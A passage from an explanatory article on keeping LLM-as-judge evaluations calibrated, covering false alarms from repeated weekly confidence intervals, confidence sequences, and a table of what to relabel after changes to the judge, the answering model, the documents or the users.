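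Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a team calculates an ordinary 95% interval from a new sample each week, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 intervals misses the true rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that all contain the true rate with the stated probability, however often the team checks. The researchers have not yet tested their full procedure on live judges.

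What an organisation has to relabel depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge model or its prompt | Run the new judge on the existing labelled answers and recalculate its error rates |
| Answering model or its prompt | Label a random sample of the new answers |
| Documents | Recheck old labels, because a correct answer may now be wrong, and sample questions about the changed pages |
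| Users or topics | Label a random sample of the new questions and their answers |

If only the judge changes, the human labels remain fully usable, provided the organisation stored the question, answer and source passages with each label. After any other change, the team needs a new calibration set to estimate the current error rate, but it can keep the old answers as fixed test cases once it has checked their labels.
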